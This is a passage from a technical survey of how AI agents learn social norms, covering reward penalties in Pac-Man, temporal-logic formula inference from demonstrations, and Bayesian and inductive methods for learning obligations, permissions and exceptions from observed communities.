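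However, the search doesn't reliably find the best penalties. For the same two norms, another set of penalties reduced DQN's hungry violations from 17.3 to 7.8 per cent of games and its forbidden ghosts from 0.206 to 0.052 per game, and lowered the score by only about 40 points.

Neufeld and colleagues compared restraining bolts with two methods that rely on a planner and an abstract model of the game. Under the vegan norm, those two methods averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, compared with less than 0.01 for the restraining bolts. Under the vegetarian norms, the methods were about equally compliant. The restraining bolts used more training data but didn't need the abstract model.

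Learning from images of the screen was harder. DQN complied almost perfectly with the vegan norm, but it broke the vegetarian norms more often than it had with the game features, because frightened ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. Training on images failed for all the norm bases that combined "hungry" with other norms. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes only when the score reaches 100, and the network could not connect that penalty to its earlier failure to eat a ghost while it was also receiving penalties for eating ghosts under the vegan norm.

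## Inferring temporal formulas from demonstrations

Designers gave the merchant, the vacuum robot and Pac-Man their norms. A newcomer to a library more often learns the rules by watching other borrowers, and several research groups have tried to build agents that can do the same. The learner has traces of a demonstrator's behaviour, a set of atomic propositions and a grammar that determines which formulas it can consider. It looks for a short formula that the demonstrator's behaviour satisfies and random behaviour often violates.

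### Fitting the data without copying it

Suppose three people each borrow a book on day 1 that is due on day 14, and return it on days 5, 9 and 12. For comparison, imagine an inattentive borrower who has a 5 per cent chance each day of happening to bring the book back. All three formulas below are true of the people the learner has watched:

| Formula | Chance that the inattentive borrower satisfies it | Length in symbols |
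|---|---|---|
| true | 100% | 1 |
| G(borrow → (back R ¬due)) | 46% | 7 |
| A list of the three observed traces | 11% | Dozens |

The formula "true" fits any behaviour, so it gives no information about the library. Requiring the formula to separate the demonstrators from random behaviour rules out "true", but that requirement alone favours the list. The list describes the norm poorly, since someone who returned a book on day 6 would violate it. It also grows with every new borrower, while the return clause stays at seven symbols, so a penalty for length favours the return clause as the data accumulate.

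Finding even a short formula is hard because there are so many to consider. With three propositions and the nine operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G, U and R, there are 93 formulas of three symbols, 6,438 of five and 559,713 of seven.

### Scoring formulas by violation cost

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz measure fit using violation cost, the discounted number of steps that a trace would have to skip to satisfy a formula. Their first objective looks only at the states that the demonstrator visited. For *m* recorded traces, a formula φ scores

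Viol(φ, τ₁) + … + Viol(φ, τₘ) − *m* · Viol(φ, random)

where the last term uses the expected violation cost of choosing every action at random. Lower scores are better, and "true" scores zero because nobody can violate it. The recordings are finite but the formulas describe infinite traces, so the learner assumes that the demonstrator acts at random once the recording stops. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that this is probably false. Assuming that the demonstrator kept trying to satisfy φ would be worse, though, because it would make every candidate formula look better than it should.

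A demonstrator can also try to obey a norm and fail. The second objective therefore looks at actions:

1. For each trace, find the cheapest set of steps to skip. This determines the automaton's memory state at every step.
2. For each state of the product process, list the actions that the demonstrator took there.
3. Build a policy that chooses at random from that list, or from all the available actions if the demonstrator was never in that state.
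4. Subtract the random policy's expected violation cost from this policy's.

Complexity is the number of symbols in the formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz used genetic programming to search for formulas that do well on both fit and complexity, considering only formulas that begin with G. They made 20 runs for each objective. Each run evolved a population of 100 formulas for 50 generations by swapping parts between formulas and altering them at random. It then returned the Pareto-efficient formulas, which are those that no other formula in the run beat on both fit and complexity.

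The first test world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state with a probability of 0.01, and not trying always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator was following G good and tried at every step, but reached the good state only once in three recordings of ten steps each. Because it was almost always in the bad state, the state-based objective gave G false, which nothing can satisfy, about the same score as G good. G false ranked first in 18 runs and G good in two.

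The action-based objective returned G good in all 20 runs. In five of them, it also returned G(good ∨ X good), which is longer but fits about twice as well by this measure (−0.94 compared with −0.46). Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the choice between such formulas to the designer, and a designer who cared more about fit than length would have picked the wrong one.

In CleaningWorld, a vacuum robot with a small battery has five units of dirt to remove. Its demonstrator followed G((X vacuum) U clean), which requires the robot to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The search never returned this formula. Under both objectives, every run returned G clean and GF clean instead. GF clean is shorter than the true formula and fits slightly better, and Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better. That is fair for this robot, but if a robot could ask somebody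 else to clean, only the true formula would still require it to vacuum.

The room was never clean in the recordings, which ended with one unit of dirt left. The learner still inferred that the robot was supposed to keep it clean, probably because the robot had removed most of the dirt, so even random behaviour would finish cleaning sooner from that point. A method that accepts only formulas true of the recorded traces would have rejected G clean, GF clean and the true formula. Tolerating failure is valuable for learning norms because people can follow a norm imperfectly.

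The main drawback was computing time. CleaningWorld has only 77 states, but the state-based search took 5.3 hours on average and the action-based one 9.1. The learner also has to know the environment's transition probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a simple reward function could represent the goal in either world and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find it faster. The experiments show that the approach can work, but not that it has an advantage over learning a reward.

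### Learning the weights of known norms

That search treats the demonstrator as following one big formula. A demonstrator with several norms may have to compromise between them, and its compromises are evidence of how much each norm matters. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz assume the learner already has a list of candidate norms and needs to learn only their weights.

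The method compares two policies. The observed policy chooses at random among the actions that the demonstrator took in each product state. The predicted policy depends on the weights *w* and gives action *a* in state *s* a probability proportional to

exp(−β · Viol(*s*, *a*))

where Viol(*s*, *a*) is the weighted violation cost of taking *a* and then acting as well as possible. The larger β is, the more consistently the predicted policy chooses the best action. It is never completely certain, which keeps the comparison well defined when the demonstrator does something unexpected. The difference between the policies in a state is their relative entropy,

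Σ π_obs(*a*) · log(π_obs(*a*) / π_w(*a*))

which is zero when they match. The algorithm adds up the discounted differences along the demonstrator's expected path and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce the total. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, since multiplying them all by the same number would not change anyone's behaviour.

The test used a three-by-three grid. The agent started in the bottom-left cell, and its moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time. One norm required it to be in the top-left "good" cell, and the other required it to stay out of the "bad" cell between the start and the good cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz also gave the learner two false candidates, the opposites of the real norms. Each demonstration consisted of ten episodes of ten steps.

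| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Demonstrator's behaviour | Recovered weights | Recovered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 | Identical |
| 0.25, 0.75 | Goes round through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 | Identical |
| 0.08, 0.92 | Goes round by the right-hand edge | 0.082, 0.898 | Identical |
| 0.06, 0.94 | Avoids the bad cell and gives up on the good one | 0, 0.934 | Different in some cells |

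The learner found the right behaviour and approximately the right weights in three cases. It could not recover the exact weights because the demonstrator takes the direct route whenever the second weight is less than about 1.82 times the first. In the top row, the learner concluded that one norm was twice as important as the other when they were equally important. This error made no difference on the grid but could in another environment.

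In the bottom row, the demonstrator had a norm about the good cell, but the other norm always overrode it. The learner gave the overridden norm no weight and assigned a weight of 0.066 to the false norm of avoiding the good cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too low. A higher value might improve the policy, but a norm that never affects what the demonstrator does is bound to be hard to detect. Like their planner for conflicting norms, the algorithm becomes impractical as the number of norms grows.

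### Comparing demonstrations with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, reduce the comparison with random behaviour to two numbers. For each formula, *p* is the proportion of demonstrations that satisfy it and *q* is the probability that random actions would. Many different demonstrators could have the same success rate *p*. The method assumes the one whose behaviour has maximum entropy, meaning that it is as random as that success rate allows. If *p* is at least *q*, the probability of the formula given *n* demonstrations is then roughly proportional to

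exp(*n* · [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))])

Formulas for which *p* is less than *q* are ruled out, since the demonstrator should do better than chance.

For the three library borrowers, *p* is 1 for all the formulas, so the score is 1/*q*³. The formula "true" scores 1, the return clause about 10 and the list about 800. This method does not penalize length, so the list would be selected unless the grammar excluded it.

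The score tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations. Suppose four of five demonstrations satisfy a formula that random actions would satisfy a tenth of the time. That formula scores 910, while a formula that all five satisfy, but that random actions would satisfy half the time, scores only 32. The learner would therefore prefer the first formula and treat the demonstration that violates it as an error.

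In the experiment, a robot on a grid of coloured tiles already knew that it had to reach a yellow charging tile and avoid red lava. A human operator wanted to add that a robot that has stepped in blue water must visit a brown drying tile before charging, and gave five demonstrations. The grammar allowed 930 candidate rules. The search took about 95 seconds and recovered the right one, which in LTLf is equivalent to

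G(blue → (brown R ¬yellow))

This is an achievement obligation of the same form as the library's return clause, with water as the trigger, drying as the required condition and charging as the deadline.

The search used logical implication to skip candidates. If two formulas are true of the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter one has the lower *q* and so scores at least as well. The algorithm therefore starts with the strictest formulas and works towards looser ones. It calculates *q* only for a formula that fits more demonstrations than the stricter formulas directly before it. The search needed 172 calculations of *q*, which made it about 5.5 times faster than checking every candidate.

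Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also give a good argument for learning formulas instead of rewards. They used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward to a simpler version of the task, without the water, and the agent avoided the lava. When they removed one charging tile, the agent crossed the lava under the same reward, because the benefit of a shorter route outweighed the penalty. A rule against touching lava applies with or without that tile. Rules also combine easily, so the robot could join the new one to its existing task with an "and".

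Maximum entropy suits deterministic environments. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) points out that if a robot sometimes slips, the maximum entropy principle would discount this possibility and so would not predict that the robot corrects its course afterwards. The paper replaces the principle with a causal version, which covers stochastic environments in general.

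### Learning an automaton from one or two demonstrations

A learner can also skip the formula and look for an automaton directly. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, do this for the same kind of grid. Wind pushes the robot into the water, and the robot then makes a detour to the drying tile before heading for the charger. If its task were only to charge and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising, because a shorter route was available. The algorithm turns this observation into a search:

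1. Choose a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled traces so far. At first there are none.
2. Use a planner to predict how an agent with that task would behave.
3. Find a point where the demonstration departs from the prediction, favouring the points that matter most for how surprising it is.
4. Take a trace that branches off there and reverse its label, for example by marking the direct route to the charger as a failure. Then return to the first step.

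The detour makes sense if the direct route is marked as a failure, so the next automaton must distinguish the two routes. The search tries to minimize the sum of the automaton's size and the demonstrations' surprise, which is the negative logarithm of their probability. It sometimes accepts a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck.

Given one unfinished demonstration and the rules about charging and lava, the algorithm found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. Given two complete demonstrations and no rules, it found that water requires drying and that lava ends any chance of success. It took 542 seconds and found more probable automata than listing them in order of size, which took 617 seconds. The learned automata still differed from the true one in places where the grid and the 15-step planning limit made different tasks look alike.

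Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues made the problem easier by removing plain tiles from the traces and merging repeated colours, which biased the search towards automata that don't count steps. This simplification is harmless for the drying rule, but it would hide a norm against standing at a counter for two steps in a row.

Other work infers different kinds of automata. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020), an agent uses queries and counterexamples to infer a reward automaton, which is closely related to a reward machine. The agent can test its guesses, while a learner that only observes others has to wait for informative behavior. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) represents tasks as probabilistic automata.

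### Choosing from templates

The number of possible formulas shrinks drastically if the learner knows their general shape. In 2018, Shah (2018), in *Bayesian inference of temporal task specifications from demonstrations*, introduced a method that uses this idea, and Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, extended it to learn from bad examples as well as good ones. Every formula is a conjunction of clauses from three templates:

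- G*a*: condition *a* always holds.
- *c* → F*b*: if condition *c* holds at the start, subtask *b* gets done.
- *c* → (¬*b*₂ U *b*₁): if condition *c* holds at the start, subtask *b*₁ comes before subtask *b*₂.

The learner only has to decide which clauses to include. It starts with a prior probability for each formula and updates it using the demonstrations. A formula with *N* clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. Shah and colleagues treat these combinations as equally likely by chance, so each added clause doubles the weight of a demonstration that satisfies the formula. This is a crude substitute for calculating how often random actions would satisfy the formula, but it doesn't need a model of the environment. When they instead gave equal weight to every formula the demonstrations satisfied, the learner favoured simple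 formulas that constrained behaviour very little.

They tested the method on people setting a dinner table. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations with eight pieces of tableware, while motion-capture cameras tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true rules were to keep one's wrists away from the centrepiece, place every piece the meal required, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. These rules amount to 12 clauses, including the implied one that the large plate goes down before the bowl. With one of the two priors they tested, the correct formula was always among the five most probable.

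With the other prior, which favours long sequences, the most probable formula had an extra clause requiring the fork to be placed before the spoon. Participants had done this in all but four of the 71 demonstrations. It was a habit, but nothing in the traces distinguishes a widespread habit from a norm that people occasionally break. A method that tolerates errors is especially likely to classify a habit as a norm, because it can treat the exceptions as errors.

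Templates are also common in learning signal temporal logic, where the learner must find numerical thresholds and time limits as well. In *Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis*, Xu and Julius (2016) studied a football match between Tromsø and Anzhi Makhachkala in which the Tromsø players wore position sensors. Their inner formula describes one player running back to defend, and their outer formula describes how many players in each group are doing so.

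Their search for the inner formula shows how easily a learner can settle on a trivial one. The formula says that a player is in one region of the pitch and soon afterwards in another. When the search put little weight on staying close to the regions the researchers had suggested, it chose two that overlapped. A player standing still in the overlap then counted as "running back", and the formula was true 6,788 times. With more weight on the suggested regions, it was true 968 times and described real runs.

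One outer formula states that whenever at least one of two particular players is running back, at least two of another three will be doing so at some point between 1 and 34 seconds later. It was right on all 99 occasions in the training data and all 42 in a separate part of the match. A formula with a narrower window, from 7 to 9 seconds later, was right 81 per cent of the time in training and only 50 per cent in the separate data. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the accuracy rate doesn't take into account how often those three players run back in any half-minute. (These are also patterns of play, which nobody is obliged to follow.)

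### Exact search

If traces are labelled good or bad, a program can find a shortest LTL formula that is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) reduces this search to a series of problems in propositional logic. For *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it constructs a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when such an LTL formula with *n* distinct parts exists. The propositional variables represent which operator is at each position, how the parts connect, and whether each part is true at each step of each trace. A standard solver tries each *n* in turn, and the first solution it finds gives a shortest LTL formula.

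The program must find the shortest formula that separates the good traces from the bad ones. Otherwise, it could record the first step at which each good trace differs from each bad one and join these observations with "and" and "or". Neider and Gavran say that such a formula overfits and is of little help in practice.

They applied the method to a protocol that computers use to elect a leader, comparing 20 runs in which the computers ended up with different leaders with 20 in which they agreed. With 12 propositions, the program produced a formula with four parts:

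¬received U committed

The inconsistent runs differed from the other set in that the first computer had committed to a leader without first receiving a message from the second.

On artificial data, the program often ran out of time once the traces had more than about 2,000 steps in total. A faster version finds formulas for small subsets of the traces and combines them into a decision tree. At its best setting, it never ran out of time on 192 test problems, and its formulas were 1.41 times as long on average. Neither version allows for labeling errors. If a librarian mislabels one late return as good, the program has to find a formula that classifies it as good, even if that formula is contrived.

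Bad examples are often unavailable. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, note that collecting them for a self-driving car could mean letting it hit pedestrians, which is unacceptable. They also cite Gold's 1967 result that no method can be sure of identifying the exact LTLf formula from good examples alone, even in the long run. Their program instead finds a formula that is true of all the examples and no larger than a maximum size set by the user. It also makes the formula as strict as possible, so that no other formula meeting those two conditions is true of only some of the traces that satisfy the chosen one.

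The program starts with the formula "true" and repeatedly searches for another formula that fits the examples and excludes some trace the current one allows. If the new formula implies the current one, it replaces it. Otherwise, the program generates a negative example, a trace that satisfies the current formula but not the new one, to remove the new formula from the search. On average, this was three times as fast as relying on generated examples alone. Preferring stricter formulas rules out "true", and limiting their size rules out formulas that only list the data.

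This approach needs no model of the environment, but without one it can mistake a fact about the environment for a norm. Suppose the library's computer sets every due date 13 days after the loan. A formula stating this fits all the data and excludes many conceivable traces, so the program may well return it, although no borrower could violate it. A learner with a model of the library could compute that random borrowers satisfy it too.

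### What the methods need

The methods for finding formulas and automata make different demands on the learner:

| Method | Examples | Model of the environment | Tolerates errors | Result reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation cost with genetic search | Good only | Yes | Yes | Formulas of 2 to 5 symbols |
| Maximum entropy | Good only | Yes | Yes | One rule from 930 candidates |
| Automaton search guided by surprise | One or two, unlabelled | Yes | Yes | An automaton over four tile colours |
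| Bayesian choice of templates | Good, and bad if available | No | Yes | 12 clauses |
| Shortest separating formula | Good and bad | No | No | Four parts, with 12 propositions |
| Strictest formula of limited size | Good only | No | No | Depends on the size limit |
| Signal temporal logic templates | Unlabelled recordings | No | Yes | One cause and one effect, with time limits |

These experiments date from 2016 to 2022, so their running times are a poor guide to what is feasible in 2026. The methods' demands are more lasting because they come from how each method defines a good formula. Even with a faster solver, the shortest-formula program would still need labels showing which traces are bad, and it would still be sensitive to mislabelled traces.

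The need for bad examples is the most serious restriction for an agent that learns norms by watching people. Most borrowers return their books, and an onlooker may not be able to tell which of the others had an excuse. An environment model is easier to get for a small simulation than for a real library. A learner that uses fixed templates needs neither bad examples nor a model, and this approach produced the longest formula, but it can find only the kinds of norms that somebody anticipated. The three dinner-table templates, for instance, cannot express a duty that starts partway through a run, such as paying a fine.

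All the methods also require someone to choose suitable propositions or measurements beforehand. In the dinner-table study, Shah and colleagues assumed that the learner knew every proposition and the labelling function, including which condition went with which piece. A learner in the library could not discover the keep-dry clause, however many careful borrowers it observed, if "dry" was missing from its list of propositions.

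## Learning obligations, permissions and exceptions from a community

Most of the methods described so far infer one formula from demonstrators who share a task. A newcomer to a library instead watches dozens of people on different errands and wants to know which rules apply to all of them. Watching many people helps because when nearly all of them do the same thing despite having different goals, those goals probably don't explain it. But some people break the rules, and some rules apply only to people in a certain role. The newcomer also needs to represent each norm separately.

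### Obligatory until someone does otherwise

The simplest approach dates from 2025. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, assume that all the demonstrators obey the norms. Their learner records what the demonstrators do in each state and draws conclusions as follows:

- The first action it observes in a state is obligatory there.
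- If it later observes a different action in the same state, both are permitted.
- Any action it has never observed in that state is forbidden.

The learner then practises the task by Q-learning, choosing only from the recorded actions, and has nothing left to learn where it has recorded an obligation.

A second algorithm compares whole trajectories to find more general duties. It lists the states that all the trajectories pass through, in order, and notes which propositions change between one shared state and the next. Each change becomes a duty. For example, if two shoppers take different routes through a supermarket but both pick up a basket and later pay, the learner infers

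F(O has-basket ∧ F O paid)

This means that at some point there is a duty to have a basket, and at the same point or later a duty to have paid. The formula has no deadline, and it is true even if a shopper with the duty to pay never does.

Scheutz and Little first tested the method on walking to the baskets in a simulated supermarket. Of the floor's 437 squares, 349 are accessible and not already at the goal. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner inferred an obligatory action for 278 of these, or about 80 per cent. It then completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while ordinary Q-learning needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. Inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours and recovered a reward for reaching the basket and a small penalty for each step, which give no information about the norms.

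The second test used two complete shopping trips with different shopping lists. The learner inferred that shoppers must get a basket, put something in it, pay, and go to the exit, in that order.

### Duties or efficient steps?

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner labels "obligatory" may just be the best one available. This was probably common in their experiments, because the demonstrator was a trained Q-learning agent. It lost 1 point per step and 50 per norm violation, and gained 1,000 for reaching the basket. After training, it would mostly repeat the same action whenever it was on a given square. An agent trained in a supermarket with no norms would do the same, and the learner would label its actions obligatory too.

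The duties from the shopping trips have the same problem. The simulation checks for twelve kinds of violation, including shoplifting, bumping into people and leaving through the entrance. Paying and going to the exit relate to these norms, but getting a basket and putting something in it are just parts of the task the designers set.

More demonstrations correct this error only if the demonstrators' choices vary. If shoppers choose at random between two equally acceptable actions, the chance that they all choose the same one is 25 per cent after three visits and 0.2 per cent after ten. If they always take the shorter of two acceptable routes, the learner will never find out that the longer one is allowed.

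The comparison with Q-learning mostly shows the value of having a teacher. Before the learner observed it, the demonstrator had already trained for 2,500 episodes and broken norms while doing so. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that copies the demonstrator's actions, but Scheutz and Little leave that comparison to future work.

The method also fails when some people in the community break the norms. If one shopper leaves without paying, the learner marks that as permitted in that state, and no later observation can reverse this. The early and late library borrowers, who share a state on day 16, cause a similar error. One pays a fine and the other doesn't, so the learner would conclude that paying is optional.

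Finally, the claim that the learner never breaks a norm assumes that actions always have their intended results. An agent that ends up in an unfamiliar state has no permitted actions there and no information about how to get out. In the basket test, the state included only the agent's position, so in a busy supermarket a permitted step could lead into another shopper.

### Rules from actions that experts avoid

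Inductive logic programming produces more general rules. Given some background facts, it searches for logical rules that cover a set of positive examples and exclude the negative ones. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (2011) applied it to norms. A designer supplied sequences of events and the outcome each should have, and the program proposed new rules or changes to the existing ones. This method can correct a rulebook, but it depends on a designer who already knows the right outcomes.

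Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, replace the designer's judgements with demonstrations. Their system needs a set of expert trajectories and a decision process that represents the task without any norms. It works in a loop:

1. A deep Q-network learns the task under the penalties imposed so far. At first there are none.
2. The system finds a state and action that the network considers best but that never appear together in the expert trajectories.
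3. An inductive logic programming system called ACUITY generalises from this example, together with earlier ones, to a logical rule.
4. Every state and action that the rule covers now carries a penalty, and the loop starts again. Newer rules carry larger penalties.

The second step improves on treating everything unseen as forbidden. If an action would help the agent reach its goal and no expert ever takes it, something other than the goal is probably deterring the experts. This inference requires knowing what the experts want. If they avoid a shortcut because it is ugly, or because they haven't noticed it, the system will still infer a norm against it.

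In a traffic simulation, the experts obeyed two norms, which were to stay on the road and to enter a junction only on a green light. The system learned one rule that makes an action invalid if it would take the car off the road, and another that makes it invalid if it would take the car into a junction on a red light. The second rule is slightly too weak because it would allow the car to enter on amber.

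Deane and Ray then enlarged the map to a ten-by-ten grid and put a pothole in the road. The experts left the road to avoid it, and the system learned a rule that every action except the detour is invalid just before the pothole. The rule about staying on the road still applied, so every action at that point broke a rule. The car took the detour because breaking the newer rule carried the larger penalty.

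Deane and Ray call these norms defeasible, but their exceptions are weaker than those in defeasible deontic logic, where an exception removes the duty. Here the car still receives a penalty for leaving the road. If that penalty were 10 per step and the newer norm's penalty were 25, the car would take a detour with two steps off the road but not one with three. The hierarchy also follows the order in which the system learned the rules, which may not match their importance.

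A person can speed up the process by rejecting a proposed rule or by pointing the system to an informative example, such as one with the pothole. The published results are a case study without accuracy figures, so they show only that the loop can produce sensible rules. A longer follow-up, Deane and Ray (2025), *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, uses weighted constraints to handle norms that may conflict.

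A written rule can also fill gaps in the demonstrations. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, learns a table that gives each possible next situation a degree of permission from 0 to 1. This is a graded version of the acceptable worlds in standard deontic logic. For example, if a situation where a car drives through a red light is permitted to degree 0.6, the rule "in every permitted next situation, a car facing a red light does not move" holds only to degree 0.4. Training reduces the 0.6 until the rule holds. Sulc concedes that a simpler, established method does at least as well on most of the tutorial's tasks. The advantage of the table is that people can inspect it entry by entry.

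### Learning from both compliance and violation

Earlier researchers tried to infer norms either from sanctions, which works badly when nearly everyone complies, or from the states that people avoid, which works badly when many people break the norms. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu et al., 2015) combined both kinds of evidence, and a 2016 paper with the same title (Cranefield, Meneguzzi et al.) gave the details.

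Their agents travel through a graph, where each node is a state. A candidate norm requires or forbids visiting a certain node at some point, visiting it immediately after another node, or visiting it at any time after another node. For each candidate, the learner keeps the odds that the norm exists compared with there being no norms at all. After each observation, it multiplies the odds by

Pr(observation | norm) / Pr(observation | no norms)

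To calculate these probabilities, the learner needs to know which plans would achieve the observed agent's goal. It assumes that some agents choose at random among the plans that comply with the norm, while the rest choose among all the plans.

Suppose there are four equally good routes through a library, and two of them go through the staff room. The candidate norm is "never enter the staff room", 70 per cent of visitors follow norms, and the starting odds are 0.5. As in the 2016 experiments, other people notice 99 per cent of violations and scold 99 per cent of the violators they notice. They also scold people for no good reason 1 per cent of the time. The possible observations then have these probabilities:

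| Observation | With the norm | With no norms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor avoids the staff room | 0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × ¼ = 0.425 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| A visitor goes through the staff room | 0.3 × ¼ = 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Someone scolds the visitor there | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9801 = 0.980 | 0.01 | 98 |
| Nobody scolds the visitor there | 0.99 × 0.0199 = 0.0197 | 0.99 | 0.0199 |

The first visitor avoids the staff room, which raises the odds that the norm exists from 0.5 to 0.85. The second goes through it and is scolded, which raises the odds to 0.85 × 0.3 × 98, or about 25. A single punished violation is therefore much stronger evidence for the norm than a single act of compliance.

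If nobody had scolded the second visitor, the odds would have dropped to about 0.005, because the learner assumes that people punish almost every violation. If it assumed that they punish one in ten, the odds would have dropped only to 0.23. Tolerant library staff could therefore easily mislead a learner that makes the first assumption.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a graph with 35 nodes and 1,932 candidate norms, seven of which were in force. They measured precision, the percentage of the learner's own plans that complied with the true norms, and recall, the percentage of truly compliant plans that the learner considered allowed. After 20 observations, the averages over 50 runs were as follows:

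| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Bayesian method: precision, recall | Data mining from sanctions: precision, recall | Plan recognition: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65, 96 | 45, 5 | 0, 0 |
| 30% | 67, 85 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 60% | 62, 81 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 100% | 57, 74 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Bayesian method clearly did best, and it still worked when every agent ignored the norms, because the sanctions remained informative. The two older methods inferred so many norms that they ruled out nearly every compliant plan. But the Bayesian method's precision of 65 per cent means that about a third of the learner's own plans broke a norm. When agents almost always followed the norms, the learner mostly found out what it was allowed to do. Between one observation and 20, its recall rose from 43 to 96 per cent, while its precision rose only from 63 to 65 per cent.

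The accumulated odds also make the learner slow to detect that a norm has lapsed. After 20 visitors in a row have avoided the staff room, the odds have grown about 40,000-fold. If the norm then disappears and visitors choose routes at random, the learner needs about 32 more observations to return to its starting odds, assuming it has no evidence from sanctions. Alcaraz lists several remedies for drifting norms from the literature, including continuous monitoring and incremental updates that avoid relearning everything.

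### Permissions and nested conditions

The 2016 method needs a complete list of candidate norms, so it can't use a language with unlimited nesting. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) removes this limit by defining a grammar that generates norms and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. The search starts with a random norm and repeatedly replaces part of it with another randomly generated part. Whether each change is kept depends on how probable the new version is compared with the old one. The search therefore tends to spend more time on norms that explain the observations well.

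The grammar can add a strong permission to an obligation or a prohibition. In the test, a robot arm moved five blocks between three zones. Whenever it put a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, except that it could put square blocks in zone 3.

The learner can detect this permission because it changes what compliant robots do. If the next block is square, a robot that obeys only the obligation never puts it in zone 3, but a compliant robot that also has the permission does so half the time. A permission that overrides nothing doesn't change behaviour, so the learner prefers the shorter norm without it.

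When at most 25 per cent of the robot's runs ignored the norm, the search usually identified the true norm, or an equivalent one, as the most probable. At higher rates, "no norm" was sometimes a better explanation. The norm the search visited most often still gave good behaviour at rates from 0 to 55 per cent, with precision of 77 to 98 per cent and recall of 88 to 98 per cent. This is good evidence that an exception can be learned from imperfect behaviour, but it comes from one norm with three trials at each rate, and the learner was given the share of runs that ignored the norm. A standard check also showed that separate searches had not settled on the same distribution, so Cranefield and Dhiman suggest that longer searches may be necessary.

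### Newcomers who assume that norms are shared

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, studied a community in which everyone can learn. They use a norm-augmented Markov game. An ordinary Markov game extends a decision process to several agents, each with its own actions and reward. The norm-augmented version adds norms, which are functions that take an agent's history and return 1 for a violation or 0 for compliance. Each agent has beliefs about which norms the whole group follows, and subtracts from its reward

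Σ Pr(*N*) · Σ *C*(ν)ν(*h*)

where the first sum covers the possible sets of norms *N*, the second covers the norms ν in each set, *C*(ν) is the cost of violating ν, and *h* is the agent's history. An agent that is unsure whether a norm exists therefore gives it less weight.

Prohibitions apply at every step, and the obligations are achievement obligations, which an agent must fulfil within a time limit. For example, when more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. When an obligation arises, the agent stops collecting rewards and plans how to fulfil it.

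To learn a norm, an agent assumes that the others already know the norms and tend to comply. It then compares how likely their actions would be with and without each candidate norm. The learner assumes that others choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, so they sometimes make poor choices. Suppose taking a neighbour's apple has a Q-value of 1 and walking past has a Q-value of 0.2. Without a norm, the probability of walking past is 0.31. If a norm against taking the apple lowers the value of taking it by 1, that probability rises to 0.55. Each time someone walks past, the odds of the norm grow by a factor of about 1.8. Oldenburg and Tan start each candidate at a probability of 0.05 and have the learner adopt it at 0.95, which in this example takes 11 observations of someone walking past. A theft reduces the odds by only about a third, so the learner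 can tolerate some violations.

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed two prohibitions and three obligations in a simulated world with apple orchards, private territories and a river that needed cleaning. Within 300 steps, the newcomer learned most of these five norms from a set of 68 candidates. Earlier methods without a planning model had needed millions of steps. The newcomer's average confidence that farmers had a duty to pay cleaners reached only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and the newcomer took this as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

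The newcomer also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end, recall was 0.83 and precision only 0.32, both now measured on the norms themselves rather than the learner's plans. It had learned roughly nine false norms for every four real ones. For instance, it concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty, because the agents cleaned regularly and so avoided this situation. It also learned several overlapping versions of the same norm. The method updates each candidate as if it were the only norm, so a norm that already explains some behaviour doesn't make its near-duplicates less probable.

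Two further experiments replaced agents over time or started without any norms:

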